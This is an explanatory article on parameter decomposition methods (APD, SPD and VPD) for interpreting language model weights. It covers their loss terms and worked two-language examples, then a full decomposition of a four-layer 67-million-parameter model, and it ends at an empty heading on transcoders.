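# Parameter-level decomposition for explaining multilingual behaviour in language models

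## Languages in a model's weights and activations

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for explaining how a neural network works. These methods write the network's weights, the numbers set during training, as a sum of simple pieces, and try to choose the pieces so that only a few matter for any one input. In a multilingual language model, researchers can use them to study whether German and French rely on the same weights, which weights determine the output language, and what else changes when someone edits those weights. Most of what researchers know about languages inside models comes from other methods, which examine what a model computes on particular texts. Those findings are easy to misread as claims about the weights.

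### Inside a language model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units in its vocabulary, such as common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The small model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Some words are a single token, while others are split into several. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) give Spanish examples in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, a study of verb agreement. *Como* ("I eat") is one token, but *escondo* ("I hide") is split into *es*, *con* and *do*.

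Next-token predictions are usually scored by cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,277 tokens would score about 10.83 nats in any language. The model of Bushnaq and colleagues scores 2.71 on held-out text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifteen for the right token.

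Each token enters this model as a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Each of the four layers adds to this vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The model then compares the final vector with the vector of each token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

Attention, one of a layer's two parts, moves information between positions in the text using four matrices. The query matrix produces a vector for the current position, and the key matrix produces one for each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information the current position receives from that key's position. The value matrix determines what information moves, and the output matrix determines where in the residual stream it is written. In "the keys on the table are", attention can carry the plurality of "keys" to the position just before the verb. Models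 run several attention heads in parallel, six per layer in this case, each with its own share of the four matrices.

The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinear function pushes negative values towards zero, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768 numbers. Each layer has six matrices in total, which makes 24 across the four layers. These hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the table of token vectors.

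The matrices are weights, and they stay the same whether the input is German, French or computer code. The vectors that pass through them are activations, which differ from text to text. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares activations to a program's runtime variables and weights to its source code. The comparison is imperfect because source code is divided into named functions, while a weight matrix is a block of numbers with no marked boundaries.

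### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one. Two vectors specify such a matrix, one for reading and one for writing. For example, if the read vector is (1, 2) and the write vector is (3, 1), multiplying each entry of the write vector by each entry of the read vector gives the matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). This matrix scales the write vector by the dot product of the input and the read vector, so every output is a multiple of (3, 1). The input (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the read vector, which gives the output (9, 3), and the input (2, −1) has a dot product of 0, which gives zero.

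Adding a second rank-one matrix that reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1) gives a sum with rows (3, 6) and (2, 2). Given (2, −1), the sum outputs (0, 2), all of which comes from the second piece, so deleting the first piece would change nothing. Given (1, 1), deleting the first piece would change the output from (9, 4) to (0, 1). Whether a piece matters therefore depends on the input. Removing or weakening a part to see what changes is called ablation.

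Whether a piece matters on a given input also depends on how the matrix is split. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 6) and (2, 2) can be split by column into two rank-one matrices, one with rows (3, 0) and (2, 0) and the other with rows (0, 6) and (0, 2). On the input (2, −1), they contribute (6, 4) and (−6, −2), which mostly cancel to give (0, 2). Removing either piece would therefore change the output substantially. Any matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many such splits, and arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one. The training losses used in parameter decomposition favour splits in which few pieces matter at a time.

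In a full model, the test is the final prediction, and later parts of the network may cancel the effect of a piece that responds strongly to the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure separately how strongly a piece interacts with the activations and how necessary it is to the model's output at a given token. The second measure, causal importance, is an estimate on a scale from 0 to 1. They expect many more pieces to interact with the activations than to be necessary, because the directions that carry information in a model overlap.

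### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why such overlap should occur. A feature here is a direction in activation space that carries one unit of information, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural". A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. A model can store more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The overlap causes interference, because one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of others. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

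Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller worked example, in which three features are represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the input exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, so the input cannot be distinguished from one with no features.

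Superposition makes single neurons and single weights doubtful units for studying languages. A neuron may respond both to French and to something unrelated. Even a neuron that detects French cleanly may matter little. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Superposition is also why Bushnaq and colleagues allow a matrix to be split into more rank-one pieces than it has rows or columns.

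Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are widely used to find features in activations. An SAE is a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary, which researchers use as an inventory of what the activations contain at one point in the model. A transcoder receives the same input as a layer, usually an MLP, and learns to imitate the layer's output, also with few features active at once. It describes the layer's computation using its own weights, which may not resemble the model's.

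### Four questions about languages

A model could hold a separate grammar for each language or use one set of weights for whatever the languages have in common, and results so far fall between the two. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared 57 languages and found that those with more similar structure share more units for subject–verb agreement. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) reports that the parameters important for mathematics partly overlap across languages, most of all in the intermediate layers.

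Researchers earlier asked whether models work in English internally. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) recounts studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that intermediate layers often favour English words before the model produces another language. The paper also reports middle layers shared across languages in a model trained on no English. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) calls an English-centred hub "plausible but not settled".

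A model can answer a French question in English, so the parts that process French input may differ from the parts that make the model produce French. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* supports this separation in Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models, where ablating a single French feature suppressed French output but left comprehension intact.

*DEPART* (2026) estimates that, for a given model and benchmark, accuracy varies between languages by about 8 to 9 points in either direction. Part of this variation, about 5 points either way, is specific to the pairing of model and language, and no measured property of the language explains it. The study attributes this part to the mixture and quality of that language's pretraining data. Tokenization matters too. Harrasse and colleagues found that their tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the early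 layers then had to reassemble. An explanation in terms of weights would also have to establish whether a weak language lacks pieces that a strong one has, or depends on shared pieces that receive poor input.

Changing how a model handles one language can also affect others. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a 2026 experiment at Goodfire, edits fitted to suppress German and preserve English often severely damaged French, Spanish and Italian too. This may happen because the languages share weights, or because an imprecise edit accidentally changes neighbouring weights.

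### A shared feature and shared weights

An SAE feature that is active in two languages can mislead, because different weights may produce it in each language. For example, German has *das Kind schläft* and *die Kinder schlafen* ("the child sleeps", "the children sleep"), and French has *l'enfant dort* and *les enfants dorment*. Suppose an SAE feature is active after *die Kinder* and *les enfants* but not after the singular subjects. One rank-one piece could still read a direction that occurs only with German plural nouns, a second could read one that occurs only with French plural nouns, and both could write to the same "plural subject" direction. Ablating the German piece would then damage agreement in German but not in French.

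Conversely, two languages can have separate features in the activations but share one piece of the weights. Take the earlier matrix that reads (1, 2) and writes (3, 1), and suppose that German plurals appear in the activations as (1, 1) and French plurals as (3, 0). Because these directions differ, an SAE might well list them as two language-specific features. Both have a dot product of 3 with the read vector, so the one piece outputs (9, 3) for either language. Ablating it would damage agreement in both.

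Studies of agreement in real models mostly go no finer than the attention head, a much coarser unit than a rank-one piece. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, examined English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. In both languages, the same head writes the subject's number along a single direction. When they added the direction they had found in English sentences, the model predicted plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects. This is good causal evidence for a shared feature but weaker evidence for shared weights, since different pieces of the head's matrices might still handle English and Spanish nouns. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found neurons specific to non-English text in a late MLP layer.

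Gidi and colleagues studied 29 languages, including German and French, using prompts modelled on conjugation exercises. They ran a model on two prompts that differed in the subject pronoun, copied the output of one attention head from one run into the other, and measured how far this restored the matching verb ending. They repeated this for every head to map which heads were important in each language. For the contrast between third person singular and plural, the maps of two languages with verb agreement had an average correlation of about 0.55, with wide variation between pairs. So the sharing of attention heads between these languages is considerable but incomplete. The study did not test the MLP layers.

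Showing that the same weights matter in German and French would not prove that the model uses one language-agnostic algorithm for both. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) makes this caveat about its "core" parameters, which it identifies by their importance in fine-tuning on each of three languages. It adds that a "language-specific" parameter may be part of a shared computation and matter more in one language.

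Parameter decomposition has provided very little direct evidence on any of this. The German experiment appears to be the only one that has applied a full decomposition to a question about languages. It was a hackathon project on the same 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and according to its write-up, the model is bad at almost everything.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Some studies rank weights or neurons by their importance to each language, which examines the model's own parts but does not divide its matrices into mechanisms. SAE studies compare the features that are active in different languages. Others use transcoders to trace computations through small models trained on controlled mixtures of languages. Attempts to decompose parts of larger models have addressed other questions, and are relevant here mainly as evidence about whether the method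 can scale to the models that people use.

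## How parameter decomposition defines a mechanism

A weight matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in infinitely many ways, so calling the pieces mechanisms requires a rule for choosing among the splits. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed choosing the split that gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input. The paper turned this rule into three requirements. The pieces must add up to the network's weights (faithfulness). Reproducing the network's output on any one input should take as few pieces as possible (minimality). Each piece should also contain as little machinery as possible (simplicity), which in practice means few directions and few layers.

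The requirements depend on one another. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single piece, because it adds up to itself and every input needs only that one. Splitting the network into individual neurons would be faithful and fairly simple, but most inputs would need many of them.

### From APD to VPD

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method in that paper, uses components that each cover the whole network. A fact such as "the sky is blue" might depend on neurons scattered over several layers, but APD aims to gather all the relevant weights into one component. For each input, APD estimates each component's contribution to the output, keeps the components with the highest scores and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest. It found the right mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks where the researchers knew what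 to expect. Braun and colleagues considered it suitable only for toy models because it took a lot of compute and tuning.

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of this procedure. Their method, SPD, uses less memory because it splits each matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A component in APD takes as much memory as the entire network. A subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers, half for reading and half for writing, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. Some mechanisms need several directions or several matrices, so researchers have to assemble these afterwards from groups of subcomponents. In SPD and its successor, "component" means such a group.

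APD also required guessing in advance how many components are active on a typical input, and its results were very sensitive to that guess. Its estimates of each component's contribution were also unreliable because they came from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the weights. That response can be close to zero even when removing the component completely would change the output a lot. SPD needs neither the guess nor the gradient-based estimates. It trains a function to predict how far each subcomponent can be ablated on a given input, and checks the predictions by ablating subcomponents at random. In toy models of superposition, this change also brought the components to almost exactly the right size; APD's simplicity penalty had made them about 10% too small.

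Bushnaq and colleagues found that random ablations were too lenient a test for language models, because decompositions trained with them alone failed badly when an optimiser chose the ablations. SPD also could not separate two unrelated computations that happened to fit into one rank-one subcomponent. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which they described in a paper dated April 2026 and posted to arXiv in October, adds a loss term to address each problem. It also includes an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents, which SPD did not need because the groups in its toy networks were obvious.

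### Causal importance and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

V₁ and U₁ are the first subcomponent's read and write vectors, and U₁V₁ᵀ is the subcomponent. Δ is the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents. For example, if the matrix has rows (3, 6) and (2, 2) and the subcomponents add up to rows (3, 6) and (2, 1.9), then Δ has rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.1). Including Δ makes the sum exact by definition, but this exactness would mean little if Δ held anything the model used. VPD therefore treats Δ as removable on every input and also penalises its size.

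Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that ablating the subcomponent at that token, fully or partly, should leave the model's final output unchanged. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay as it is, and a value of 0.95 means that it can be reduced by up to 5%.

Measuring these values directly would take an impossible number of trials, so a second network learns to predict them. SPD used a tiny network for each subcomponent, and its only input was the dot product of that subcomponent's read vector with the activations. VPD uses a single transformer for all subcomponents. It receives the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every position in the passage, including later ones. This network may therefore have information about a passage's language even when it predicts values for the subcomponents of a matrix whose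 own input is the same for German and French.

VPD tests the predictions by running the model with altered weights. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0.3, the mask lies between 0.3 and 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, where 0 removes the subcomponent and 1 leaves it intact. Masks differ from token to token, so the model in effect runs with different weights at each position.

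VPD then uses KL divergence to compare the masked model's next-token probabilities with those of the original model. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. This comparison doesn't use the true next token, so if a model predicts German badly, a good decomposition has to reproduce the bad predictions.

Training uses the result of the comparison to update the read vectors, the write vectors and the importance predictor together. When the predictor gives a subcomponent too low a causal importance, the masks damage the output, and training raises the value. A small penalty on every causal importance pushes the values down.

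### Removing the parts in every combination

Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same no matter which of the unneeded subcomponents are removed, or to what degree. They call this mechanistic faithfulness. It is stricter and harder to check than whether the output stays the same when all the unneeded subcomponents are removed at once.

The stricter rule matters when two parts cancel each other. Suppose part A adds 5 to the score of a particular next word at a French token, and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the easier test would rate both as unneeded. But removing A alone lowers the score by 5, and removing B alone raises it by 5, so under the stricter rule both have a causal importance of 1 at that token. A researcher who relied on the easier test and deleted A, perhaps because of something it does in English, would unknowingly damage the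 French prediction.

The easier test would also accept decompositions unrelated to how the network works. In an example from Bushnaq and colleagues, each training text gets a made-up low-rank piece that reproduces the model's output on that text by itself, and one last piece brings the total to the true weights. Every text then needs exactly one piece, but the result is only a lookup table. The stricter rule excludes it because switching on a few of the other pieces would ruin the output.

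Explanations that pass the stricter test can also be combined. If one set of subcomponents accounts for a German text and another for a French text, the two sets together should account for either text. A researcher needs this property to build a description of how a model handles German from separate analyses of German sentences.

No one can try every combination, so VPD samples them in two ways. Stochastic masks use random values of r. For adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts the values of r step by step to maximise the damage. The two can give very different results. Suppose 100 subcomponents with a causal importance of 0 affect one output score, half of them adding 1 and half subtracting 1. Random masks typically shift the score by about 3, because most of the effects cancel. An optimiser that keeps every positive contribution and removes every negative one shifts it by 50.

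Such a result can occur even when the decomposition is right. In a model with many features in superposition, unused parts all produce a little interference, and an optimiser with enough freedom could align it all in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues would still like to call those parts unimportant. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the optimiser use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it finds combinations that do damage in general. Training uses a scheme that takes less compute, in which the optimiser carries its values over from one batch to the next and improves them three times on each.

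The shared values are well suited to questions about languages, because deleting a model's German means deleting the same parts whatever text comes next. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough, and their published decomposition withstands only a limited search.

### The five loss terms

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | Property it enforces | Weight |
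|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output under the most damaging masks found | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Causal importance, summed over subcomponents | Minimality | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that many tokens need | Simplicity | 0.0001 |
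| Size of Δ | The squared entries of Δ | Faithfulness to the weights | 10,000,000 |

The weights on the loss terms differ so much partly because the terms are on different scales. Stochastic reconstruction is used alongside the adversarial version because it keeps training from stalling early on and from improving the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

The importance minimality penalty sums each causal importance g raised to a power p, which falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A causal importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty when p is 2, but about 0.40 when p is 0.4. The penalty therefore starts in a form that is easier to optimise and ends close to a count of the subcomponents that have any importance.

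The frequency term is there because rank one does not guarantee simplicity. Two rank-one matrices with the same write vector but different read vectors add up to another rank-one matrix. If they belong to unrelated computations that never occur at the same token, importance minimality does not favour keeping them separate, because the merged piece is important whenever either original would have been and the total is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers in some decompositions, where certain subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

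Let s be the total of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all the tokens in a batch. The frequency penalty for that subcomponent is

s × log₂(1 + s)

divided by the number of tokens in the batch. Because of the logarithm, one subcomponent that half the tokens need costs more than two that a quarter of the tokens need each. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this by description length. Storing a subcomponent with limited precision introduces a small error wherever the model uses it, so a widely used subcomponent has to be stored with more bits to keep the total error down. They arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, however, and are not confident that it is the best choice. This matters for multilingual models, because there the frequency term can settle whether two languages appear to share a mechanism.

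### A worked example with two languages

In an invented example, a matrix receives the input (1, 0) at German tokens and (0, 1) at French tokens, and must produce the same output u for both. The output might mean "the subject is plural". The rank-one matrix u(1, 1)ᵀ produces u in both cases because its read vector (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with either input. As a single subcomponent, this matrix would be important in both languages.

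Two subcomponents work equally well. One reads (1, 0), the other reads (0, 1), and both write u. They add up to the same matrix, so Δ is zero in either case. At a German token, the French subcomponent has a dot product of 0 with the input, so removing any fraction of it doesn't change the output. The same holds for the German subcomponent at a French token. Both decompositions therefore reproduce the output exactly under every permitted mask.

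In a batch with 1,000 tokens of each language, where every causal importance is 0 or 1, the single subcomponent is important at 2,000 tokens and the two separate ones at 1,000 each. Both decompositions therefore score 1 per token on importance minimality. The frequency penalty, however, is log₂(2001), or about 10.97, per token for the single subcomponent and log₂(1001), or about 9.97, for the pair. VPD's training would favour the pair, and a researcher might report two language-specific mechanisms in a matrix that treats the languages exactly alike.

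The same arithmetic separates unrelated computations, and nothing in the formula could distinguish the two situations. Braun and colleagues discussed a similar question for APD. They expected a good decomposition to yield "cat" mechanisms and "car" mechanisms, but no "cat OR car" mechanism unless the network had machinery dedicated to that combination. With the matrix u(1, 1)ᵀ, it is hard to say what would make the machinery for "German or French" dedicated, because the weights are the same whether or not we describe it that way.

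The incentive to split is weaker when one language is rare. With 1,900 French tokens and 100 German ones, the pair scores about 10.68 per token, only 0.29 lower than the single subcomponent. With an even mixture, the difference is 1. A model's training data can therefore affect how strongly the method favours separate subcomponents for a rare language.

VPD's grouping step would not merge the German and French pieces, because it merges subcomponents that tend to be important at the same tokens, and these two never are. A researcher would have to compare their write vectors to discover that both write u.

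A single subcomponent can also be split when the French and German inputs overlap. If French tokens now arrive as (0.6, 0.8) and German ones still as (1, 0), a single subcomponent can read (1, 0.5), which has a dot product of 1 with both. In the split version, the German subcomponent reads (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for German and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for French. The French subcomponent reads (0, 1.25), which gives 0 for German and 1 for French. The two read vectors again add up to that of the single subcomponent, the reconstruction is again perfect, and the frequency penalty is again lower for the pair.

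However, real tokens of the same language produce different inputs, which limits how much two languages can overlap before a split stops working. If one German token has the input (1, 0.1), the French piece contributes 0.125u to its output, which may be too little to matter. But if French were at (0.99, 0.14), very close to German, the French piece would have to read roughly (0, 7.1). It would then contribute 0.71u for the same German token, and VPD could no longer treat it as removable.

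If both languages arrive as (1, 0), the ablation rule prevents a split into language-specific subcomponents. Two subcomponents that each read (1, 0) and write u would look language-specific if the importance predictor used activations elsewhere in the model to detect the language and switch on only the right one. But the masks also allow both to be fully on, which makes the output 2u instead of u. The two could instead read (0.5, 0) each, so that their outputs add up to u. Both would then be important at every token, and the importance minimality penalty would be 2 per token. A single shared subcomponent has a penalty of 1, so the method favours it.

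Whether VPD finds a shared piece therefore depends on how earlier layers represent the languages as well as on the matrix itself. If those layers already represent German and French along the same direction, VPD should find one shared piece. If they represent the languages separately, the frequency penalty can produce two pieces even where the matrix performs the same operation on both.

### What more inputs rule out

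Real models have many more kinds of input than this, and each one restricts the possible splits. In a larger version of the example, the input has three numbers, for plural, German and French. German plurals arrive as (1, 1, 0) and French plurals as (1, 0, 1). The matrix reads (1, 0, 0), so it responds to the plural regardless of language. If plurals are the only inputs, the matrix can still be split into a German piece that reads (1, 0, −1) and a French piece that reads (0, 0, 1), even though it looks like a clear case of sharing.

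This split causes a problem for French singulars, which enter the matrix as (0, 0, 1). The matrix should output nothing for them, but the German piece contributes −u and the French piece +u. These cancel, so neither piece can be removed alone, and both count as causally important at tokens where the single subcomponent has no importance. With 1,000 plurals in each language and the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used, the split is no longer better than the single subcomponent once the batch contains about 75 French singulars. No other split avoids this problem, because a piece that responds to neither German nor French singulars must ignore both language numbers, and it will then respond equally to plurals in either language.

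So varied data should remove many spurious language-specific pieces, if the same language signals also occur where the mechanism is inactive. It is unclear how many would remain in a real model, and apparently no one has published a measurement.

Whether a method finds one shared mechanism or many specific ones can depend on its settings, as a toy network studied with both APD and SPD shows. The network computes simple functions of 100 input features with 50 neurons, then passes the results through an output matrix. APD split this matrix into 100 components, roughly one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all important on every input, which makes them a single mechanism shared by all the features. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe that SPD's result is correct and that APD's came from a poor guess at the number of active components. But when they set SPD's importance penalty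 too high, it also moved towards one piece per feature.

In that run, the mistake was detectable because the reconstruction error rose. The same check would not work in the two-language example, because both decompositions reproduce the output perfectly.

### How far a decomposition is unique

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from five random starting points. They matched each subcomponent in one run to the closest one in another and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.48 for write vectors and 0.52 for read vectors, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. The runs therefore have much in common but are far from identical.

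Transcoders trained the usual way, to imitate each layer separately, were more consistent, scoring 0.81. Cross-layer transcoders, which also write to later layers, scored 0.61. When the researchers trained both kinds on the model's final output, which is how VPD is trained, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.35. Training on the final output may therefore cause much of the inconsistency, since it leaves more freedom in how the intermediate steps are described.

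Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. Imperfect training could also produce these scores, and the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a count of German-specific subcomponents from one run is weak evidence until other runs give a similar count.

Some of the variation between runs could be harmless. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey applied SPD to a toy network that contained a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. SPD found two subcomponents that add up to this matrix. Infinitely many other pairs have the same sum, and since nearly every input needs both members, only the sum is meaningful. If this were the main source of variation in VPD, grouping subcomponents into components should make the runs more similar. Grouping raised similarity only slightly,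 from 0.28 between whole rank-one matrices to 0.32 between grouped components. However, the grouping procedure had not been carefully tuned, so this is not strong evidence against the idea.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) points out that narrow data leave a decomposition underdetermined, because they cover only some of the directions that the model uses. In the first version of the two-language example, if the data contained only German tokens, at (1, 0), a subcomponent reading (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −5) would fit perfectly, with an unused piece making up the difference. Ablating any of these would have the same effect on German. On French, ablating the (1, 0) subcomponent would do nothing, ablating (1, 1) would remove the output, and ablating (1, −5) would multiply it by six. A decomposition meant to show how an edit to German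 affects French therefore has to include French in its data.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows the choice in another way, by tying each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations. The result therefore depends on how well those features describe the model.

Redundancy creates a different kind of ambiguity. Suppose that two parts of a model can each make it continue in German, so the output changes only if both are removed. VPD's rules allow one part to have a causal importance of 1 and the other 0, and importance minimality favours this over rating both as important. Which part gets the 1 may be arbitrary, and the model might still write German after that part is deleted. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition could lose mechanisms in this way, and say the problem is unsolved for full decompositions as well as for their own narrower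 ones.

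## The decomposition of a complete 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated VPD mainly by decomposing their own four-layer model. Earlier work had decomposed toy networks and single layers of larger models, but not a complete language model trained on ordinary text. How much this decomposition can reveal about languages depends partly on how much text in other languages the model was trained on.

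### Mostly English training text

The model was trained on part of the Pile, an 825 GiB text collection from the research group EleutherAI. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (*The Pile*, 2021) ran language-identification software on the whole collection, and it classified 97.4% of the text as English. They caution that such software has problems, particularly with rare languages. Three of the collection's 22 parts are multilingual: YouTube subtitles, web pages linked from Reddit, and EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages.

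Bushnaq and colleagues trained on an "uncopyrighted" subset, probably *Pile Uncopyrighted*, a public version of the Pile that leaves out five parts, including the subtitles and the Reddit-linked pages. EuroParl remains and, based on the sizes that Gao and colleagues list, makes up about 1% of what is left. Other parts also contain some non-English text, so a reasonable guess for the total non-English share is between 1% and 3%.

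The training run covered about 52 billion tokens, so 1% is roughly half a billion. If the 21 languages had equal shares, German would account for about 25 million of those. A model can learn a lot from even a small share. A model that Gao and colleagues trained on the Pile scored 1.12 bits per byte on EuroParl, compared with 2.71 for one trained on English web text (lower is better).

Rarity may cause more trouble for the decomposition. VPD was trained on batches of 64 passages, so a German parliamentary passage would appear in perhaps one batch in thirty. The frequency penalty favours separate pieces for computations that occur at different tokens, but it works within a batch, so it does not favour separating German from English in the other twenty-nine.

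### Ten thousand subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues gave the 24 matrices a total of 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were in use: each had an average causal importance above one in a million over all tokens. An average token needed about 205 of them, or 2.1%.

A subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, and a subcomponent of an MLP matrix contains 3,840. The 205 subcomponents needed at a token therefore contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million in the original matrices. All 9,972 subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the original matrices. So the decomposition gives a short description of what happens at one token, but its description of the whole model is not much shorter than the weights.

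The threshold for counting a subcomponent as in use could hide narrow German mechanisms. If 0.05% of tokens are German, a subcomponent that is essential at one German token in a thousand has an average causal importance of 0.0000005, so it would count as unused.

Many subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text. In the second layer's attention, for example, one key subcomponent responds to the word "it", and one value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Two others, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, and together they direct attention to the last few tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly.

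This mechanism is spread over several heads, and the layer's other query and key subcomponents also span more than one head. This complicates cross-language comparisons that treat the head as the basic unit, such as the one by Gidi and colleagues. Two languages could use the same head for different mechanisms, or share a mechanism that no single head contains.

VPD is designed to find pieces that few tokens need, so it might miss mechanisms that are in constant use. The always-active pair shows that it can find one such mechanism, but separating two that nearly every token needs would be harder. In this corpus, whatever keeps the model writing English is probably in constant use, whereas a mechanism for French would rarely be active. A researcher might therefore find distinct French pieces and no English ones, even if the model handled both languages in the same way.

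### How well the pieces reproduce the model

If the causal importances are right, the model should still predict text well with only the subcomponents they mark as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues tested several ways of switching off the rest. In every case except the original model, they also removed Δ, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents do not account for.

| What the model keeps | Cross-entropy (nats) | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
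|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With all subcomponents on, the loss rises by only 0.01, so little of what the model does depends on Δ. Keeping only the subcomponents with some causal importance raises the loss to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from about one in fifteen to one in nineteen. Random masks raise the loss less because, on average, they leave the supposedly unneeded subcomponents half on, so those subcomponents must still contribute something.

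As the last column shows, the original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so by this measure the reduced model resembles an early version of the original. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparable figure, from earlier work that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder. The resulting model matched GPT-4 at 10% of its training. The comparison favours VPD, which replaced every layer, but it assumes that the two models used their training about equally efficiently.

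These losses are averages over text that is almost all English. If 1% of the tokens were in other languages, a rise of 1 nat in the loss on those tokens would raise the average by only 0.01 nats, which equals the difference in loss between the original model and the one with all subcomponents on. A good average loss is therefore weak evidence that the decomposition is accurate for German or French.

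### Ablations chosen to do damage

The decomposition reproduces the original model's predictions less accurately when an optimiser chooses which of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents to ablate. The KL divergence from those predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of about 8. By 160 steps, the ablated model is much worse than that because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

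Since harmless interference may account for some of this, Bushnaq and colleagues propose that a decomposition should withstand the ablations someone might realistically make, rather than be completely robust. Their example is an attempt to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. That set is unlikely to also be precisely tuned to disrupt the model on texts about other subjects.

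The same reasoning applies to someone who removes the subcomponents that matter only in German. It is less reassuring if an optimiser chooses the edit, because the search could exploit the same weaknesses that the adversarial test exposes. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better methods could make decompositions substantially more robust, so they do not attribute the failure at 320 steps to interference alone.

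These results suggest that, on ordinary text, the 205 or so subcomponents marked as needed at a token can perform most of the model's computation there, and that the predictions hold up under random and lightly optimised ablations of the others. They do not show that the other 9,800 are irrelevant at that token.

### Comparison with transcoders

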